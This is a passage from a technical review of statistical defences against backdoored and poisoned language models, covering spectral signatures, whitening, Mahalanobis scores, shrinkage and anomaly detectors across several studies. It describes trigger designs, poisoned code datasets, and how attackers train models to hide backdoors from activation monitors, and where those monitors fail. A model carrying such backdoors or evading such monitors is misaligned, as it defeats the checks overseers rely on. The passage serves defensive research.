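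Variance is spread very unevenly across directions in the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B examined in *Learning What to Forget* (2026). With every representation scaled to length one, the top 50 of 4,096 directions held 47% of the variance for toxic texts and 40% for safe ones, compared with 1.2% under an even spread. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also found uneven variances in models with only one to four layers, and whitening made the variances much more equal.

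A single high-variance direction can make the raw test fail, as in the two-dimensional example. If clean examples have a standard deviation of 100 along that direction and 1 along all the others, and 5% of the examples are poisoned, a shift along one of the other directions must be about 459 long before the top singular vector aligns with it.

A large activation does not always mean a large variance. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) uses the term "massive activations" for values that exceed 100 and are at least 1,000 times the median. They occur in a few fixed dimensions and on only a few tokens. If such a value is the same for every example, subtracting the mean removes it. A defender who takes the representation from another token may never encounter it.

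High-variance directions can also contain the difference a defender is looking for. In the Llama representations, the first 28 directions accounted for 90% of the measured difference between toxic and safe texts. Whitening would add little if a poison shifted representations mainly along such directions.

### Code models: one raw direction or many

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested the 2018 method on models that summarise Python functions. The attacker adds a trigger to a function and replaces its summary with a fixed, reassuring sentence. The trigger can be fixed (the same piece of code or name every time), grammatical (code generated at random from a set of rules) or adaptive (dependent on the function that contains it).

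Le and colleagues poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of all training examples, rather than of one class, because summarisation has no classes. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. The defences varied in the number k of raw singular vectors used for scoring, the model that supplied the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of the data removed (10% or 15%). The study did not compare layers. The table shows the average attack success after removal and retraining.

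| Poison rate | k = 1, 2 or 3 | k = 10, 15, 20 or 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

At a poison rate of 1%, one to three directions were clearly not enough. This fits the variance formula, because a 1% share adds about a fifth as much variance as a 5% share for the same shift, so the poisons' direction ranks lower. Le and colleagues recommend a small k at the higher poison rates, but the differences at those rates are well within the reported uncertainty. They also pool k = 1 with k = 2 and 3, so the averages don't isolate the top direction.

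The defence usually failed when 10% of the training data was poisoned, even though more poisons should make the direction easier to find. One reason is that it had to catch far more of them. If 1,000 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, removing 1,500 examples that include 900 poisons leaves a poison rate of 1.2%, and a rate of 1% was enough for every attack to succeed. The defence's success was therefore only weakly correlated with the share of poisons caught (0.31), and more strongly correlated with the share of the remaining data that was clean (0.76).

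Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered the average attack success from 78% to 67%. CodeBERT's representations did somewhat better against fixed and grammatical triggers and CodeT5's against adaptive ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped in all three cases, so neither model's representations were clearly better.

Earlier code research usually set k to 10. Choosing the best setting for each attack with hindsight lowered the attack's success in five of nine cases, by an average of 50 percentage points. (The paper reports six cases and 41.67 points, but its table contains only five improvements.) Against the grammatical trigger, the best setting reduced success from 100% to 4.3% at a poison rate of 5%, but only to 99% at a rate of 10%. To choose settings this way, a defender would already need triggered examples for testing the retrained models.

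Le and colleagues also tried a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with 1% poison. Raising k from 10 to 50 halved the success rate of the adaptive trigger, from 25% to 12.5%, and of the grammatical trigger, from 100% to 50%. The fixed trigger still succeeded every time. The two drops may be chance, because the share of poisons left in the data hardly changed for those triggers, and the success rates are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests very few test examples.

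No choice of distance would help much against a different kind of attack. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studies poisoned models that write code from a description. The attacker leaves the description unchanged and replaces the safe code with a vulnerable version, so there is no trigger. The raw test used the output of the encoder, the part of the network that reads the description. Its best F1 score was 0.34, with CodeT5+ and 20% poison, and its score never exceeded 0.07 with CodeBERT.

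The encoder's output depends only on the description, so in a given network, a poisoned example has the same representation as its safe counterpart. The poisoned and clean groups can differ only in the kinds of task that the attacker chose to poison. If those tasks are typical, both the Euclidean and the Mahalanobis separation are close to zero, and whitening does not help. A layer that also processes the code might be more useful.

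### DUP's Mahalanobis score

Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, use Mahalanobis distance to screen the inputs to a language model that someone else has trained. The defender has a small set of clean texts but not the original training data. The procedure is:

1. Split the clean texts into a calibration set and a validation set.
2. At each layer, compare the spread between classes with the spread within them on the calibration set, and keep the three layers with the highest ratio.
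3. At each of these layers, compute the mean of the calibration representations and a shrunk estimate of their covariance.
4. Compute a new input's Mahalanobis distance from the mean at each of the three layers, and average the results.
5. Compute a second score from how the input's representation changes between successive layers. Stack the changes as the rows of a matrix and divide its largest singular value by the sum of all its singular values.
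6. Standardise both scores and add them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Flag the input if the total exceeds a threshold that about 5% of the clean validation texts exceed.

Hu and colleagues call the score in step 5 a spectral signature, but they compute it from a single input's path through the network, whereas the 2018 test compares many examples at one layer.

The covariance in step 3 also differs from Σ in the earlier sections because it pools all the classes. In a balanced two-class task, the difference between the classes adds so much variance that each class mean lies less than one standard deviation from the overall mean along the line between the two class means. A triggered input that only moves from one class to the other would therefore not stand out. DUP has to detect some other difference, such as a direction that represents the trigger.

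Hu and colleagues tested DUP on BERT, BART, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using two review datasets and one news dataset. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, a biblical style and a particular sentence structure. Poisoned examples made up 20% of the training set and a larger share of the target class. DUP's average AUROC was 0.981, compared with 0.946 for the best of three other defences. DUP missed 6.3% of triggered inputs and flagged 5.9% of clean ones. The subtler triggers were harder to detect in BERT, where DUP missed 44% of the short reviews with the sentence-structure trigger.

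Nearly all of this performance came from the Mahalanobis part. Over twelve combinations of model and attack on the short reviews, its average AUROC was 0.953 alone and 0.965 with the second score. Most of the gain came from BART with rare-word triggers, where AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.993. In two other combinations, the second score made detection slightly worse.

Massive activations may partly explain why the second score added so little. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that one very large row can dominate the top singular value of a matrix whose rows represent the tokens of a prompt. The layer where a massive activation first appears could similarly dominate the top singular value of DUP's matrix, for both clean and triggered inputs, if the representation includes the affected token.

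The choice of layers mattered more. Averaged over the same twelve combinations, AUROC was 0.74 with the first half of the layers, 0.94 with the second half, 0.89 with all layers and 0.97 with the three selected layers. The paper has no Euclidean baseline, so its results don't show how much whitening contributed.

Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the model to keep poisoned representations close to clean ones at every layer. With BERT, DUP's full defence, which also retrains the model to forget the backdoor, still reduced the attack's success rate to at most 12.3%. The attacker penalised Euclidean distance, so a short shift along a low-variance direction would add little to the penalty but could still have a large Mahalanobis length. An attacker who penalised Mahalanobis distance instead would be a harder test.

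### How shrinkage restores Euclidean distance

DUP needs a shrunk covariance because its calibration set is small. Hu and colleagues report competitive results with as few as 200 clean texts, of which 100 are for calibration. BERT has 768 activations per layer, so the ordinary covariance of 100 examples can't be inverted. Shrinkage replaces the estimate Σ̂ with

(1−s)Σ̂ + sτI,

where τ is the average variance over all directions and s is between 0 and 1. Along an axis with variance λ, the new variance is (1−s)λ + sτ. Narrow axes become wider, and wide axes become slightly narrower. When s is 0, the distance is Mahalanobis. When s is 1, it is Euclidean distance divided by √τ.

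In the two-dimensional example, the clean variances are 100 and 1, so τ is 50.5. The table shows the measured length of a shift of 6 along each axis. The last column shows the average squared length of poisons shifted along the narrow axis minus that of clean examples, in clean standard deviations.

| s | Shift (0, 6) | Shift (6, 0) | Excess squared length for (0, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.60 | 18 |
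| 0.01 | 4.9 | 0.60 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.61 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.69 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.3 |

Even light shrinkage can make a search for high variance fail. At s = 0.05 and a poison share of 5%, the rescaled class has variance 1.03 along the wide axis and 0.78 along the narrow one, so the top singular vector again points along the wide axis, which is the wrong one. As with ordinary whitening, a defender who knew Fisher's direction would still get a separation of 6.

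A few directions with very large variance strengthen the effect by raising τ. If one of 4,096 directions has variance 1,000,000 and the others are near 1, τ is about 245. At s = 0.05, shrinkage then adds about 12 to every variance. The measure still gives little weight to the high-variance direction, but it is nearly Euclidean across the others.

### Mahalanobis scores on altered language models

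Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produces by an unusual internal process, and backdoors are a convenient test case. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compared several detectors on the same backdoored models. One trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and another was a biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. They also trained a model so that its response to the tag would evade a Mahalanobis detector.

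The Mahalanobis detectors used eight layers, 4,409 clean examples and shrinkage of 0.05. One version first scaled each representation to the same length. Keenan and colleagues propose the influence method, which makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs. The table shows AUROC.

| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis after length scaling | Influence |
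|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, 1,024 training examples | Gemma 2B | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, 4,096 training examples | Gemma 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Tag, 1,024 training examples | Llama 8B | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Tag, 4,096 training examples | Llama 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| Biography | Gemma 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |
| Tag, trained to hide | Gemma 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 1.000 |

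Mahalanobis distance worked well for the simple tag once the model had learned the backdoor, but it was close to chance for the biography. Scaling the representations to equal length helped in every test, which suggests that differences in raw length mostly interfered with detection. The influence method was far more accurate but took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations.

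M may have been large despite the poor result for the biography. These detectors score an input by its whitened length, which hides a shift among the ordinary variation of thousands of activations. Gemma 2B has 2,304 activations per layer. With Gaussian data and an exact covariance, an AUROC of 0.554 at a single layer corresponds to M of about 3.6. At that M, projecting onto the right direction would give an AUROC above 0.99. Another detector that used the same layers reached 0.761, so the activations contained information that the Mahalanobis score missed.

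Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this explanation more directly in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one group of names, and by a faulty rule when it contained another. With only trusted examples to learn from, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. On the same activations, the local outlier factor, which compares how densely examples cluster around a point and around its neighbours, scored slightly higher, at 0.846 and 0.762.

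They also adapted SPECTRE, whitening the unlabelled test data with the trusted covariance and giving more weight to directions with excess variance. This raised the averages to 0.936 and 0.791. The method has the advantage of using all the test examples together, but its success suggests that whitening works better when the defender also looks for a direction. Because the method measures distance from the trusted mean, it avoids the problem that made the 2018 score nearly useless when half the class was poisoned.

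None of these detectors worked on every task. On Llama, their averages were high for arithmetic but close to chance for several other subjects, including some where the model had learned the faulty rule.

Johnston and colleagues also calculated the squared Euclidean distance between the two group means, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Mahalanobis detection therefore tended to succeed when the shift was long. This does not favor one measure over the other, because if 4,096 activations all had the same variance, a ratio of 0.01 would already correspond to M of about 6.4.

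### Trusted clean data or a robust estimate

A trusted clean sample avoids masking. It also works when poisons are common, as in the tests of Johnston and colleagues, which violate SPECTRE's assumption that poisons are rare. If half of the suspect data are poisoned, a robust estimator has no clean majority to rely on.

The clean sample must be large, though. For Gaussian data, a covariance estimated from n clean examples in d dimensions gives a projection that keeps, on average, about 1 − d/n of the squared separation, even if the defender knows Δ. With the 4,409 examples and 2,304 activations in the Gemma tests, it keeps 48% of M², or about 69% of M. Shrinkage or using fewer directions can reduce the loss, but both may hide shifts along narrow directions.

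A trusted sample can also come from the wrong distribution. Johnston and colleagues took trusted examples from easy questions and test examples from hard ones. In their set of science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data and over 99% were "false" in the test data. On Mistral, detectors had an average AUROC of only 0.524 on this set. Such a mismatch does not always prevent detection, since the average on Mistral was 0.909 for a set of population questions with a similar imbalance.

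The mismatch can cause false alarms, because a clean input can look poisoned if the trusted data contains few inputs of its kind. Suppose that the representations of "true" and "false" answers lie six standard deviations apart. If the trusted sample is 99% "true", it has little variance along the line between them, and a typical "false" answer lies 5.1 estimated standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.95 if the sample is balanced.

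A robust estimate uses the suspect data, so its clean examples come from the right distribution and usually outnumber those in a separate clean reference set. But SPECTRE's guarantee holds only when there are far more examples than activations, so for a language model with 4,096 activations, the defender would have to reduce the number of directions first.
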